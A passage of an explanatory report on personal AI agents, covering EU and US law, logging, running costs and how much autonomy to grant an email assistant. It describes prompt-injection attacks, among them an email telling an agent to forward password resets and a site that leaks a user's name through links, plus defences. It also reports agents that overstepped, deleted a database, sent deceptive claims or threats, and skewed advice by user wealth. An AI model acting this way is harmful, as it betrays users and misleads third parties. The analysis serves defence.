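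The AI Act has applied in stages since February 2025 and already binds the companies behind general-purpose models. The Dutch government, answering questions in the Tweede Kamer (the lower house of parliament), noted that developers of the most capable models must identify and reduce systemic risks, which far-reaching autonomy and access to other software could create. The Act's transparency rule matters whenever an agent writes to strangers, and a signature such as "sent by an AI assistant" is an easy way to satisfy it.

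The Act's strictest duties concern high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A team building for one of these uses should check the date in the current official text of the Act. An ordinary email assistant is not high-risk, but an employer who uses it to rank job applicants may turn it into a high-risk system.

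### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. About twenty states have their own, usually with thresholds that exempt small businesses. California's rules on automated decisions come closest to Article 22. From January 1, 2027, businesses covered by the state's privacy law must give notice before they use software to replace, or largely replace, human judgment in significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans or healthcare. They must also explain how the software was used and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. Human involvement exempts a decision only if the reviewer can interpret the software's output, examines it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision, so routine approval would not be enough here either.

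Consumer-protection law covers much of the rest. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and states have similar laws, so many of a company's obligations come from what it promises about its product. For example, if a company advertises that its agent always asks before it sends a message, and the agent does not, the advertisement may be deceptive even where no privacy statute applies.

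Contract law can bind users to agreements their agents make. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. A seller whose agent accepts an offer may therefore have to honour it, and blaming the agent is a weak defence. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger the chatbot had misinformed.

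In two American lawsuits, third parties have sued the companies that build such software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. In 2024 a federal judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' legal agent, without deciding whether any discrimination took place. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose browser assistant shops in customers' Amazon accounts. Perplexity argued that its users had given permission. In March 2026 a federal judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, finding it likely to show that Perplexity also needed Amazon's permission. Perplexity appealed. If other courts agree with the judge, a user's saved login will not be enough to make an agent's visit lawful, and the company that makes the agent will need to check each website's terms.

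### Keeping logs and deleting data

Security and liability law give a team reasons to keep detailed logs, which it needs to reconstruct errors, prove that a person reviewed a decision and answer claims. Under the Product Liability Directive, courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer does not comply. Claims can arise up to ten years after a product reaches the market, and later for some injuries. But the same logs contain other people's correspondence, and the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires.

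The right to erasure applies only on specified grounds, for example when the controller no longer needs the data. It also has exceptions for data that the controller must keep by law or needs for legal claims. The AI Act creates one such legal duty by requiring providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. The mere possibility of a future lawsuit is unlikely to justify keeping complete mailboxes for ten years. Security has no exception of its own, so a controller that wants to keep a log for security must show that it still needs the data for that purpose and that this need outweighs the person's interests.

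The usual legal solution is to split the log by purpose and give each part its own contents, readers and deletion date. The AEPD supports several elements of this. Its list of measures includes traceability, but also strict retention periods, hiding users' identities and selectively not logging some activity. For the translator's assistant, the result might look like this, with illustrative periods:

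| Record | What it contains | How long to keep it | What happens when the curator asks for erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working log | Full text of messages and results | 30 days | Delete the passages about the illness |
| Security log | Time, action, permission used and message number | 12 months | Keep it if still necessary, with access for fewer people |
| Incident file | Only the entries about one error or dispute | Until the matter ends | Keep what the claim requires |
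| Deletion record | Request number, date and stores cleared | Until the last backup expires | Keep it, without repeating the deleted fact |

A message number still counts as personal data while someone can use it to find the curator's email, so the security log also needs protection and a deletion date. Because of the split, after 30 days the translator can show that the assistant moved a call and under which permission, but may no longer be able to show which sentence led it to do so. A team that expects disputes to arise later can lengthen the first period for payments and contracts and keep it short for everything else.

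A court can override a deletion schedule. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had deleted themselves. The duty to preserve new conversations ended that September. The AEPD now warns users that a provider may retain data under a court order. A privacy notice should therefore not promise deletion in every case, and the software needs a way to pause deletion only for the records in a dispute.

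### A checklist for dots in Europe

Some European employers may have had legal duties since September, because Le Recul's *OpenAI lance les dots, des agents qui travaillent sans vous* (2026) reported in October that Business Premium accounts already had access to dots everywhere. However, Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) describes the December 2 expansion as the first arrival of dots in the European Economic Area (EEA), the UK and Switzerland. The Plus, Pro, Business Standard and Business Premium plans now include dots worldwide, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

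The AEPD suggests that users ask what an assistant can see, what it can remember, what it can do in their name, where it sends their data and whether it affects anyone else. An organisation can ask its supplier further questions, and Hennis turns the AEPD's expectations of providers into a purchasing list that includes an activity history, a way to stop the assistant immediately, control over memory and a simple way to exercise data rights. The checklist below combines these questions with the duties above. Its second column describes the product and does not judge whether OpenAI or its customers comply.

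| Question | What is known about dots | What to settle and record before use |
|---|---|---|
| Is the use purely personal? | The same product serves households and businesses | If any work is involved, who is the controller and which contract covers the provider |
| Did anyone decide to switch it on? | Enterprise accounts have dots by default | Who approved it, for which staff and which tasks |
| What is the purpose? | Dots look for ways to help before the user asks | The specific purposes, and which apps to leave disconnected |
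| Whose data can it see? | Connected mail includes letters from people who do not use dots | The lawful basis, the notice to clients and a rule for health data |
| Where do the data go? | Messages that owners text to a dot pass through another company, Linq | The companies and countries involved, and the safeguards for transfers outside the EEA or UK |
| Can it sign in and pay? | Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that dots can sign in with a password manager, and that Plus users in the US gained a purchasing feature called Wallet | Which sites and payments to allow, and whether each site permits agents |
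| Can someone find and delete a memory? | Users cannot view or delete single dot memories | How OpenAI will help answer a request within a month |
| Could it decide something important about a person? | Dots can act on email and other apps | Which decisions to prohibit, such as rejecting applicants, and who reviews the rest |
| Who would notice a breach? | Dots keep working while their owners are away | Who receives alerts at weekends and who notifies the regulator |
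| Which product rules apply? | OpenAI keeps changing the models and apps behind dots | The date and version in use when something goes wrong, since the new liability rules start on December 9 |

A private user who asks a dot to compare internet bills can stop after a few of these questions, but the translator needs answers to nearly all of them.

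## Paying for always-on agents

A chatbot uses computing power when someone sends it a message, while an agent with a heartbeat uses some every half hour, even if nothing has happened since the last heartbeat. The owner of a self-hosted agent pays for this directly. A company that sells an agent for a flat subscription pays for it first, and may later raise prices or lower usage limits to cover the cost.

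### The parts of the cost

| Part | What determines it | Does it continue when there is nothing to do? |
|---|---|---|
| Model tokens for tasks | How many tasks the agent does and how long they are | No |
| Model tokens for wake-ups | How often the agent wakes and how much text it loads | Yes |
| A computer for the agent | Hours running, processors and memory | Yes, unless something suspends it |
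| Storage of files and memory | Gigabytes kept | Yes, at a low rate |
| Checks, compaction and logs | Actions taken and length of history | Mostly no |

Model providers charge separately for input and output tokens. Most of an agent's bill is for input, because the model processes its instructions, memory and history again at every step. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11.7 million requests made over two weeks on a large commercial agent platform. The median request contained 70,026 tokens of input and produced 188 tokens of output.

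On that platform, 35.8% of tasks started automatically. Their median input was 27,400 tokens per request, compared with 52,000 for tasks that users started. Of the recurring tasks, 88.3% belonged to groups that typically repeated every 30 minutes or less. The heaviest 5% of sessions produced 56.1% of all requests, and most of those requests came from sessions in which users had started every task. Wake-ups are therefore a moderate load for a whole platform, but for someone who gives an assistant a few jobs a day, they can cost more than the jobs.

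Compaction costs more than most owners would guess. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers 35,037 sessions from one day of a coding agent's use. The agent compacted its history 3,170 times, and each time the model read 176,000 tokens on average and took about two and a half minutes. Safety checks, loop detection and similar extra calls used 6.5 million input tokens, just over 1% of what compaction used. But the agent made only about one such call for every 13 sessions, so an agent that has a second model review most of its actions will spend more on these checks.

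### Wake-ups that find nothing

The monthly cost of the text loaded at wake-ups is:

wake-ups × tokens loaded each time × price per token

A heartbeat every 30 minutes runs 1,440 times in 30 days. If each one loads 20,000 tokens, the agent uses 28.8 million input tokens. At an illustrative $3 per million, that costs $86.40 before the agent does any useful work. The table uses standard list prices from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Claude prices are calculated from Anthropic's charge for cached text and the ratio of that charge to the full price.

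| Model | Price per million input tokens | 1,440 wake-ups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $288.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $230.40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $115.20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $57.60 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $28.80 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $2.88 |

These figures cover one model call per wake-up. An agent that opens the mailbox needs a second call to read the result, and automatic tasks in Zheng and colleagues' data used a median of two calls. Without caching, the second call doubles the cost.

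Waking the agent every two hours cuts the cost to a quarter, but the translator may then wait two hours for a draft reply. Loading 5,000 tokens instead of 20,000 saves the same amount, but it usually means leaving out the main conversation, including any instructions the translator gave there.

Switching to a cheaper model saves the most money per wake-up, but that model is then the first to read emails from strangers. The owner should therefore test how well it resists emails planted by attackers, and not rely on test results for the expensive model.

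The owner can also avoid most empty wake-ups by having an ordinary program check the mail server and call the model only when there is new mail. This uses no tokens on nights when no mail arrives. But the agent then reacts only to events, so it would not notice that its owner forgot to send an invoice.

OpenAI's newest price list cuts the token price of eligible background requests by 30% if they may take up to two hours, and by 40% if they may take up to eight. Spare capacity at night probably explains part of the discount. On Zheng and colleagues' platform, requests on weekday nights fell to 17.6% of the daytime level, but the chips still drew 80% of their daytime power. The discount suits an overnight summary better than a half-hourly heartbeat, because the next heartbeat could start before the last one had finished.

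### When prompt caching helps

Before a model writes anything, it must process the whole input. With prompt caching, the provider stores the result for a limited time. If the next request begins with exactly the same text, the provider reuses the stored result and charges much less for that part.

Storing the text costs extra. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and twice the price to store it for an hour. Each reuse also renews the stored copy. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, a million input tokens cost $2 normally, $2.50 or $4 when stored, and $0.10 when reused. A half-hourly heartbeat of 20,000 tokens would then cost:

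| Arrangement | Input cost for 30 days |
|---|---|
| No caching | $57.60 |
| Five-minute cache | $72.00 |
| One-hour cache, with identical text each time | $2.96 |
| One-hour cache, with 2,000 new tokens each time | $8.42 |

The five-minute cache makes a 30-minute heartbeat more expensive, because the owner pays to store text that expires 25 minutes before it is needed. Waking every four minutes with the same cache would cost only $21.60, because each wake-up would renew the cache before it expired. OpenAI's newest list offers 30-minute and 12-hour caches instead. The 30-minute cache is a poor choice for a 30-minute heartbeat, because a heartbeat that waits for a conversation to finish may arrive just after the cache expires.

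Caching also works only up to the first difference in the text. If a runtime puts the current time at the top of the instructions, the rest of the instructions can't be cached. Adding a line to a memory file has the same effect on everything after that line.

Chang and colleagues measured the cost of cache misses in a coding agent's sessions. The provider kept cached text for five minutes, while most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes. In 59.4% of sessions, cached text expired at least once before the agent needed it again. Reprocessing expired text made up 31.5% of the total cost, which the researchers estimated from Claude Opus 4.6's prices. At those prices, a miss cost 12.5 times as much as a hit. The ratio is now 25 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 50 for Claude Fable 5.2, so the timing of wake-ups matters more than it did.

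### Temporary sandboxes and persistent computers

An agent also needs a machine where it can run programs and open web pages. Isolating it there is a security matter, but the choice of machine determines how much the agent costs while idle.

| Design | What survives between jobs | Cost while idle |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent cloud computer | Files, running programs and logged-in browser sessions | The full hourly rate |
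| Suspended computer | Files and, in some systems, running programs | Storage of the saved copy |
| Temporary sandbox | Only what the runtime copies out | None |

Temporary sandboxes are cheap but usually have a minimum charge. In an older version of Anthropic's price list, the code sandbox costs $0.05 an hour, with a five-minute minimum. At that rate, opening a new sandbox for each of 1,440 heartbeats a month would cost $6.

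AI CERTs, a certification company, cites example rates for a persistent machine of about $0.0895 an hour for each virtual processor and $0.00945 an hour for each gigabyte of memory, taken from the preview of an Amazon hosting service. At those rates, one processor and one gigabyte running for 720 hours would cost $71.24. Two processors and four gigabytes, which suit a web browser better, would cost $156.10. Google charged about a tenth more before it lowered its rates.

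Agents spend most of that time waiting. The median coding session in Chang and colleagues' data was active for only 20% of its duration. *Agents are sessions, not requests* (Williams and Nardini, 2026) cites a separate study of GitHub Copilot, in which agents in typical sessions with several prompts waited for their users about 80% of the time. The two measurements agree closely, but both concern programmers, and a personal assistant may well wait longer.

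Williams and Nardini of Google describe a way to avoid paying for a machine while an agent is idle. Their system, Agent Substrate, copies the idle agent's running programs and files to cheap storage and gives its place on the machine to another agent. When the next request arrives, the system restores the copy on any free machine. In their example, a programmer sends two prompts an hour and each takes 396 seconds of work, so the agent is busy for 22% of the day. If it stays loaded for two minutes after finishing each prompt, it occupies a machine for 29% of the day.

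Google advertises savings of up to 40%, less than that 29% might suggest. An operator probably has to keep spare machines for when many users send prompts at once. If idle agents occupy every place, a new request waits up to five seconds by default and then fails. Agent Substrate does not suspend idle agents automatically, so a team that installs it without writing an idle timeout saves nothing.

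### A monthly bill

The bill below is for an assistant like the translator's, which does ten tasks a day. It uses GPT-6.1 Sol's prices of $2 per million input tokens, $0.10 per million cached input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, plus Anthropic's charges for storing cached text. The amount of work and the price of storage are assumptions.

| Part | Simple setup | Cost | Cheaper setup | Cost |
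|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Five calls per task with 50,000 tokens each, 90% cached | $28.50 | The same | $28.50 |
| Wake-ups | Every 30 minutes, no caching, with a short reply | $59.56 | One-hour cache, 2,000 new tokens each time | $10.38 |
| Computer | One processor and one gigabyte for 720 hours | $71.24 | Five minutes for each wake-up and task, 145 hours in all | $14.35 |
| Storage | 20 gigabytes at $0.10 each | $2.00 | The same | $2.00 |
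| Checks | 900 checks of 10,000 tokens on a $1 model | $9.00 | The same | $9.00 |
| Total | | $170.30 | | $64.23 |

In the simple setup, wake-ups and an idle computer account for more than three-quarters of the cost. The tasks use 75 million input tokens, over twice as many as the wake-ups, but cost half as much because their calls come within seconds of each other and can reuse the cache. In the cheaper setup, tasks become the largest cost, which the owner can reduce only by giving the agent less to do or choosing a cheaper model.

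Storing the full text of every call would take roughly half a gigabyte a month and cost a few cents, so the reason to delete logs is to protect other people's privacy.

The prices will go out of date quickly. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the input price of GPT-5.6 Luna from $1.00 to $0.20 per million tokens, according to a post on its forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less*. Anthropic had planned to raise the price of Claude Sonnet 5 from $2 to $3 in September but kept the lower price. Hosting companies also add charges. In February, Google began billing for stored agent sessions and for its memory service, Memory Bank, according to *GCP in April 2026* (2026). An owner who budgets for a year should recalculate every few months.

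### Grok Bot, Muse and dots

Companies that sell agents by subscription ran into these costs in the autumn of 2026. On October 20, SpaceX told investors that its agent, Grok Bot, had reached 800,000 paid weekly users, twice the number in September. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Elon Musk called this the fastest growth of any product he had seen. On November 1, a customer asked Musk to reset a usage allowance that had run out four days early. He replied that the cost of serving Grok Bot "was unsustainably high relative to revenue".

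TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026) collects complaints from that week. One customer's usage rose from 56% to 100% of the allowance in an hour, and another estimated that the service had become three times as expensive. Some were angry that they had no warning of the change. These are individual reports, and it is unclear whether the cuts affected all three plans, which cost $30, $100 and $200 a month.

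Musk has not published Grok Bot's costs or revenue. If every paid user were on the $30 plan, it would bring in $24 million a month. Serving those users at the $170 each in the simple bill above would cost $136 million. SpaceX runs its own models and does not pay list prices, so its real costs are lower, but the comparison shows how a flat fee can fall far short of costs. SpaceX also rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, so it gives up rental income on the capacity Grok Bot uses. Musk said the company aims to divide capacity equally between its own products and its tenants, though Grok Bot might end up using most of it.

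Meta has the same problem with Muse, which attracted 10 million users in its first weeks. Mark Zuckerberg told analysts in October that Muse is costly to run and that Meta expects to make it ten times as efficient within a year.

OpenAI at first offered dots to individuals only on its $100 Pro plan. Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, told reporters in early November that dots were "on the compute heavy side" (Forlini, 2026, *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*). At launch, OpenAI sent every task to GPT-6 Astra, then its largest model. On November 3 it introduced a router that sends some tasks to smaller models such as GPT-6.1 Terra, which costs a tenth as much as Astra at list prices. It released GPT-6.2 Sol two weeks later and extended dots to the $20 Plus plan on December 2.

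OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Sol costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on more challenging everyday tasks, Forlini reports. The figure comes from LifeVal, OpenAI's own test of tasks such as booking classes and ordering groceries. It is plausible, because the earlier GPT-6.1 Sol already cost a fifth as much per token and OpenAI says the new models need fewer output tokens. But the test excludes the cost of a cloud computer for each dot and of wake-ups that find nothing. The lower plan price shows that OpenAI is willing to serve more people at $20, but $20 may not cover the cost. *The Information* reported that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, more than it had planned.

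### The demand for ordinary processors

Language models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs). The rest of an agent's work, such as opening web pages, running code and deciding which program to call next, runs on ordinary processors (CPUs). Data centres built for chatbots have few CPUs for each GPU.

Tom's Hardware's *Amazon cracks down on 'CPU waste' among engineers* puts the traditional ratio at four or eight GPUs to one CPU and reports that it is moving closer to one to one. An interviewee in Semiconductor Engineering's *Agentic AI Is Changing Data Center Architectures* said demand for Intel's CPUs is rising because CPUs handle all the coordination in an agent's work. Such claims come from an industry that sells processors, and neither article gives a measured ratio.

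Tom's Hardware also cites a report by *The Information* that Amazon's cloud division told its engineers in May to stop wasting CPU capacity so that customers would have enough. Engineers said they now waited days for a machine they used to get within hours. The report is based on what employees told a journalist about internal requests, so it does not establish that Amazon's customers waited too.

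*Agentic AI could force a rethink of enterprise AI server design* (Swain, 2026) reports better evidence from a study by researchers at Microsoft Azure and the University of Texas at Austin, who combined records from Microsoft's cloud with experiments on open-source agents. In one experiment, a single job grew into 580 model calls and 552 tool calls, and the work passed between the two kinds of processor hundreds of times. The CPUs were nearly idle for long periods and then suddenly very busy. An operator therefore has to choose between buying enough CPUs for the peaks, which leaves them idle most of the time, and buying for the average, which makes agents wait.

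Chang and colleagues found something similar. In five of the ten kinds of agent they studied, tools and their environments took at least as much time as the model. A test job took 54 seconds when eight coding sandboxes had separate processors and 66 seconds when they shared a pool. The heaviest sandbox needed 28 gigabytes of memory. These are mostly programming and research workloads, and an assistant that answers email needs much less.

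### How Google fits more agents on a machine

On October 22, 2026, Google announced Agent Compute Engine, a hosting service that gives each agent session its own microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly. Google built it because ordinary cloud machines cannot serve hundreds of millions of agents, according to *Agent Compute Engine deep dive* (Venkatapathy and Jnagal, 2026).

Le Fil IA's *Google présente Agent Compute Engine pour exécuter des agents IA* (2026), an AI-written summary, describes two ways the service saves memory. Many agents share one copy of the operating system in memory, and the machine makes a private copy of a part only when an agent changes it. The service also saves the state of idle microVMs and pauses them. The program that calls the model runs outside the microVM, so in principle a wake-up that only checks for new mail would not need to start the microVM.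 This would reduce the 145 hours in the cheaper bill to 25.

Google already runs its own Gemini work agent on the service. It has not announced a price or a date for a customer preview, according to EconoTimes' *Google Cloud Plans Preview of Isolated Agent Compute Engine* (2026). It also has not published how many agents fit on a machine or how fast they start, according to Le Fil IA's *Google Cloud lance Agent Compute Engine* (2026). The design is sensible, but outsiders cannot yet tell how much it saves.

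In Google's test of a related product, summarised in thenote.app's *Do more with less*, one machine held only 61 OpenClaw agents in microVMs because each needed its own operating system. With gVisor, a lighter form of isolation, it held 88, which cut the cost per agent by over 30%. Sharing memory between microVMs is a way to reduce the same overhead while keeping the separate operating systems.

Independent measurements support the general idea of suspending idle machines. When Chang and colleagues moved coding sandboxes out of memory while the model was generating a response, average memory use fell by more than three quarters and jobs took at most 0.5% longer. But peak use only halved, and an operator has to buy enough memory for the peak.

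### Spending caps and usage limits

An agent can spend money while no one is supervising it. Tom's Hardware mentions a coding agent that ran up $1.8 million in token costs in July 2026. Anyone who pays per token needs a spending cap that the provider or the runtime enforces, not just an instruction telling the agent to be economical.

A single monthly spending cap can block important work. If heartbeat wake-ups use up the allowance by the 24th, the reminder about the museum's deadline on the 26th never runs. Wake-ups should therefore have their own budget, which can run out without much harm, with a separate reserve for scheduled jobs and the user's own requests. If the money for safety checks runs out, the runtime should hold back the actions that need a check, since letting them through would turn a budget limit into a security failure.

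When a provider reduces an allowance, the people who depend on the agent may not notice at first. The translator, for example, can't tell a heartbeat that never ran from one that found nothing. The runtime should therefore report every missed run through a channel that does not need the model. If it also sends a short daily note confirming that all jobs ran, users can infer from a missing note that something may be wrong.

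Providers can prevent much of the trouble by announcing changes before they take effect. A useful notice states the old and new limits in units customers can check, the date of the change, and which scheduled jobs will no longer fit. EU law partly requires this for consumers. Under the Digital Content Directive, a company may change a continuing digital service only if the contract allows it and gives a valid reason. If the change harms the consumer in more than a minor way, the company must give reasonable notice, and the consumer can normally cancel for free within 30 days. Halving an allowance would probably count as more than minor. The directive does not cover the translator's business use, so freelancers and employers have to look for similar terms in their contracts.

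Anyone who relies on an agent also needs a way to keep working without it. For the translator, that could mean keeping deadlines in a calendar with its own reminders and having a readable copy of the agent's memory. A self-hosted agent can switch to a second model provider when the first refuses requests, but the owner has to set up the account, test the permissions and agree to the data protection terms beforehand. The runtime should also limit how much missed work it catches up on afterwards. If it runs every missed heartbeat at once when the allowance resets, it can use much of the new allowance on messages that no longer matter.

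## Choosing how much autonomy to offer

Even if the translator protects the mailbox, the schedule and the memory separately, the assistant can still be unsafe, because an attacker can use one feature to reach another. Whoever offers or approves an agent therefore has to assess its features together.

### Two rules for combining features

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) against giving one agent all three of the following: access to private data, exposure to text an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. In his example, an email asks an assistant to forward its owner's password-reset messages to the attacker and then delete them. He advises users to remove one of the three rather than rely on a filter, since a filter that stops 95% of attacks still lets a persistent attacker through.

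Meta built on this idea in its Agents Rule of Two, which closely resembles the AEPD's Rule of 2. Under Meta's rule, an agent should do no more than two of these three things within one session: process untrustworthy inputs, have access to sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally.

Meta's rule also covers attacks in which no data leaves, such as an email that tells the agent to wipe the mailbox, because "change state" includes actions such as deleting a file. Meta intends the rule to last until research makes it possible to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Like the AEPD's rule, it allows all three only under supervision such as human approval, according to a summary by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC.

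Applied to four email assistants, the rule gives these results:

| Assistant | Outside text | Private data | Sends or changes things | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises the inbox and does nothing else | Yes | Yes | No | Passes |
| Writes to clients from the translator's own notes and never opens mail | No | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| Answers strangers' questions about published prices, without access to the mailbox or calendar | Yes | No | Yes | Passes |
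| Reads the museum's email, checks the calendar and replies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fails without supervision |

Most people want the last assistant. Asking the translator to approve every reply satisfies the rule, but the protection depends on how carefully the translator checks each one. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

The translator can also keep all three properties and narrow the last one. Without approval, the runtime could send messages only to listed clients and only in fixed forms, such as "Thank you, Tuesday at three works for me", with the model choosing a time from the free slots. A hijacked model could then reveal little more than when the translator is free. Any reply in the model's own words would need approval.

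This works only if the runtime controls every way data can leave, and some are easy to miss. Willison's blog collection *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without approval. If the email included an image stored on an attacker's server, opening it could send private data to that server in the request for the image. An assistant that only writes drafts could leak data in the same way, so the translator should preview drafts as plain text.

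### How memory undermines the rules

The Rule of Two applies within one session, but a note planted in one session can take effect in another. A session without inbox access seems to satisfy the rule even if it loads such a note before writing to clients. Any session that loads a note derived from outside text should therefore count as processing outside text.

Memory is itself private data. In July 2026 Willison described an attack by Ayush Paul on Anthropic's ordinary Claude chat, which had memories of its user and a tool for reading web pages. The tool could not open an address the model had made up, but it could follow links on pages it had already read. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and a message telling the model to spell out the user's name by following them. The site's log recorded the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped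 the tool from following such links. Because no mailbox was connected, a user who checked whether the chat had access to private data might have thought it had none.

Trend Micro, which sells protection for agents, argues that OpenClaw's persistent memory makes a compromise worse because the agent has more to reveal. In its view, memory amplifies existing risks rather than creating a new category. That seems right, because memory can supply both the private data and the untrusted text. A rule that counts those two properly does not need memory as a fourth item.

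### Harm without an attacker

Both rules were designed to guard against prompt injection, and an agent that follows them can still do serious damage. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database had two of the three properties, access to a sensitive system and the ability to change it, but nothing in the founder's account suggests that it had read malicious text.

Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026) tested what happens when an agent pursues a harmless goal too hard. Six assistants tried to recover £350 for a train ticket after the 28-day claim limit had passed. They could send email freely, although the researchers intercepted every message and simulated the replies. Over 15 simulated days, Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages, 50 of them to the office of the user's member of parliament. Claude Fable 5.1 told five organisations that the user's mother was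 ill and falsely blamed her illness for the late claim. Three assistants threatened court proceedings.

A limit of two messages per company would have prevented most of Grok's messages, but it would not have stopped Fable from mentioning the illness in its first message.

Personal data can also distort an agent's advice. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Mireshghallah, 2026) reports 325,000 experiments in which 13 agents chose flights, health insurance or graduate programmes. Eight systematically picked more expensive options for wealthier users, even though the requests were identical. Some did so even when told to find the cheapest option, and they could infer wealth from unrelated emails. Hiding financial details largely removed the difference, but hiding other details could make it up to 40% larger for insurance. For users to notice this, an approval screen would need to show cheaper flights alongside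 the chosen one.

### What autonomy is worth

The most detailed figures on the value of personal agents come from OpenAI, which sells one. In *LifeVal*, Yang, Proehl and colleagues (2026) asked 3,837 people how much they would have paid in 2025 for a perfect digital assistant's help with activities such as managing money or finding childcare. Added up over 148 kinds of activity, the answers imply about $1.7 trillion a year in the United States. That is about $6,300 for each of roughly 270 million adults, or 26 times the yearly price of a $20 monthly plan. The figure shows broad interest but is a poor forecast of spending, because people valued each activity separately, apparently without having to fit the total into a budget, and imagined an assistant that makes no mistakes.

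The same researchers based 169 test tasks on ones that people had done repeatedly in their own lives. The agent receives the person's ChatGPT history and files, works on simulated websites, and earns points from an automatic grader. Park (2026) took the scores from OpenAI's charts for *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*, a post on a Korean developers' forum. They rose from 49.3% for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, to 80.0% for GPT-5.6 in July and 80.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September. Park cautions that the scores may include partial credit, so 80.6% is not necessarily the share of tasks completed. He also found no public copy of the test that outsiders could use to check the results.

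Access to personal information matters in the LifeVal test. The models' most persistent failure was wrong information or advice, and they often missed key details in the person's conversations. *今天，OpenAI发布AGI新标准！价值1.7万亿美元，接管全球80亿人类* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that scores fell sharply when the researchers removed the extra background supplied with each task. These results support giving an agent more information, but they do not show that it should act unsupervised, because LifeVal does not compare an agent that acts alone with one that prepares the same work and waits for approval.

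These tasks are also expensive. GPT-5.6 scored 82.6% at its highest setting and cost an estimated $9.65 per attempt, while GPT-6 Astra cost $20.04 for nearly the same score. The email tasks in the monthly bill above cost less than ten cents each. One LifeVal task a week at $9.65 would more than double the translator's spending on tasks.

The best-known figure for the benefit of memory is a 39% improvement that Anthropic reported in 2025 on an internal test of agents that search for information. Rijo (2026), in *Agent memory*, explains that this version of the agent had both a memory tool and automatic removal of old tool results from the context window. Removing old results alone produced a 29% gain, so adding memory raised performance from 1.29 to 1.39 times the baseline, a further improvement of about 8%. Because the test concerned search, it provides little evidence about whether an assistant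 should remember a client's habits for months. On the HEAMS benchmark, which used communication tasks, memory produced a far larger benefit but also far more leaks.

There is little evidence about which tasks people keep delegating to agents. SpaceX reports 800,000 paid weekly users of Grok Bot and Meta reports 10 million users of Muse, but neither figure shows which tasks people delegate or how many people keep using the agents. None of the large companies' agents is much more than four months old, so long-term retention is still unknown.

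### What defences cost in completed tasks

One way to defend an agent is to separate the user's instructions from everything else it reads. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system called CaMeL that does this. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model, which has no tools, extracts details such as a date from emails and web pages. The software tracks where each value came from and checks it against security rules before using it in an action. Because the first model never receives the emails, they can't add steps to the program, though they can still supply a wrong date.

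CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The 2026 memory studies by Das and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues, described earlier, allow similar comparisons. The last column applies each difference to the translator's 300 tasks a month.

| Defence | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Extra failures a month |
|---|---|---|---|
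| CaMeL | 84% | 77% | 21 |
| Store only what the user writes | 99% | 89% | 30 |
| Block sending after the agent has read the inbox | 99% | 71% | 84 |
| PerMIT, with GPT-5.4 checking entries | 89% | 83% | 18 |
| PerMIT, with Kimi K2.5 and a small checking model | 91% | 71% | 60 |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. For PerMIT, the first percentage assumes a system that makes every checking decision correctly, so the full loss compared with an undefended agent may be larger. If the translator needs six minutes to do a failed task by hand, these losses add up to about two to eight hours a month. Two hours a month is reasonable for keeping strangers out of the mailbox, but eight would lead many people to turn the defence off.

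OpenAI offers a simpler defence called Lockdown Mode, which limits the network requests that an attacker could use to extract data. Injected text can still make an answer wrong. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode reduces functionality and is meant for people at higher risk. Willison welcomed it because the limits do not depend on a model's judgement, but inferred that ChatGPT's normal settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker.

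### Four versions of the email assistant

The table compares four ways to set up the translator's assistant for ten tasks a day.

| | Reads on request | Drafts and waits | Sends within set limits in the background | Acts freely with full memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
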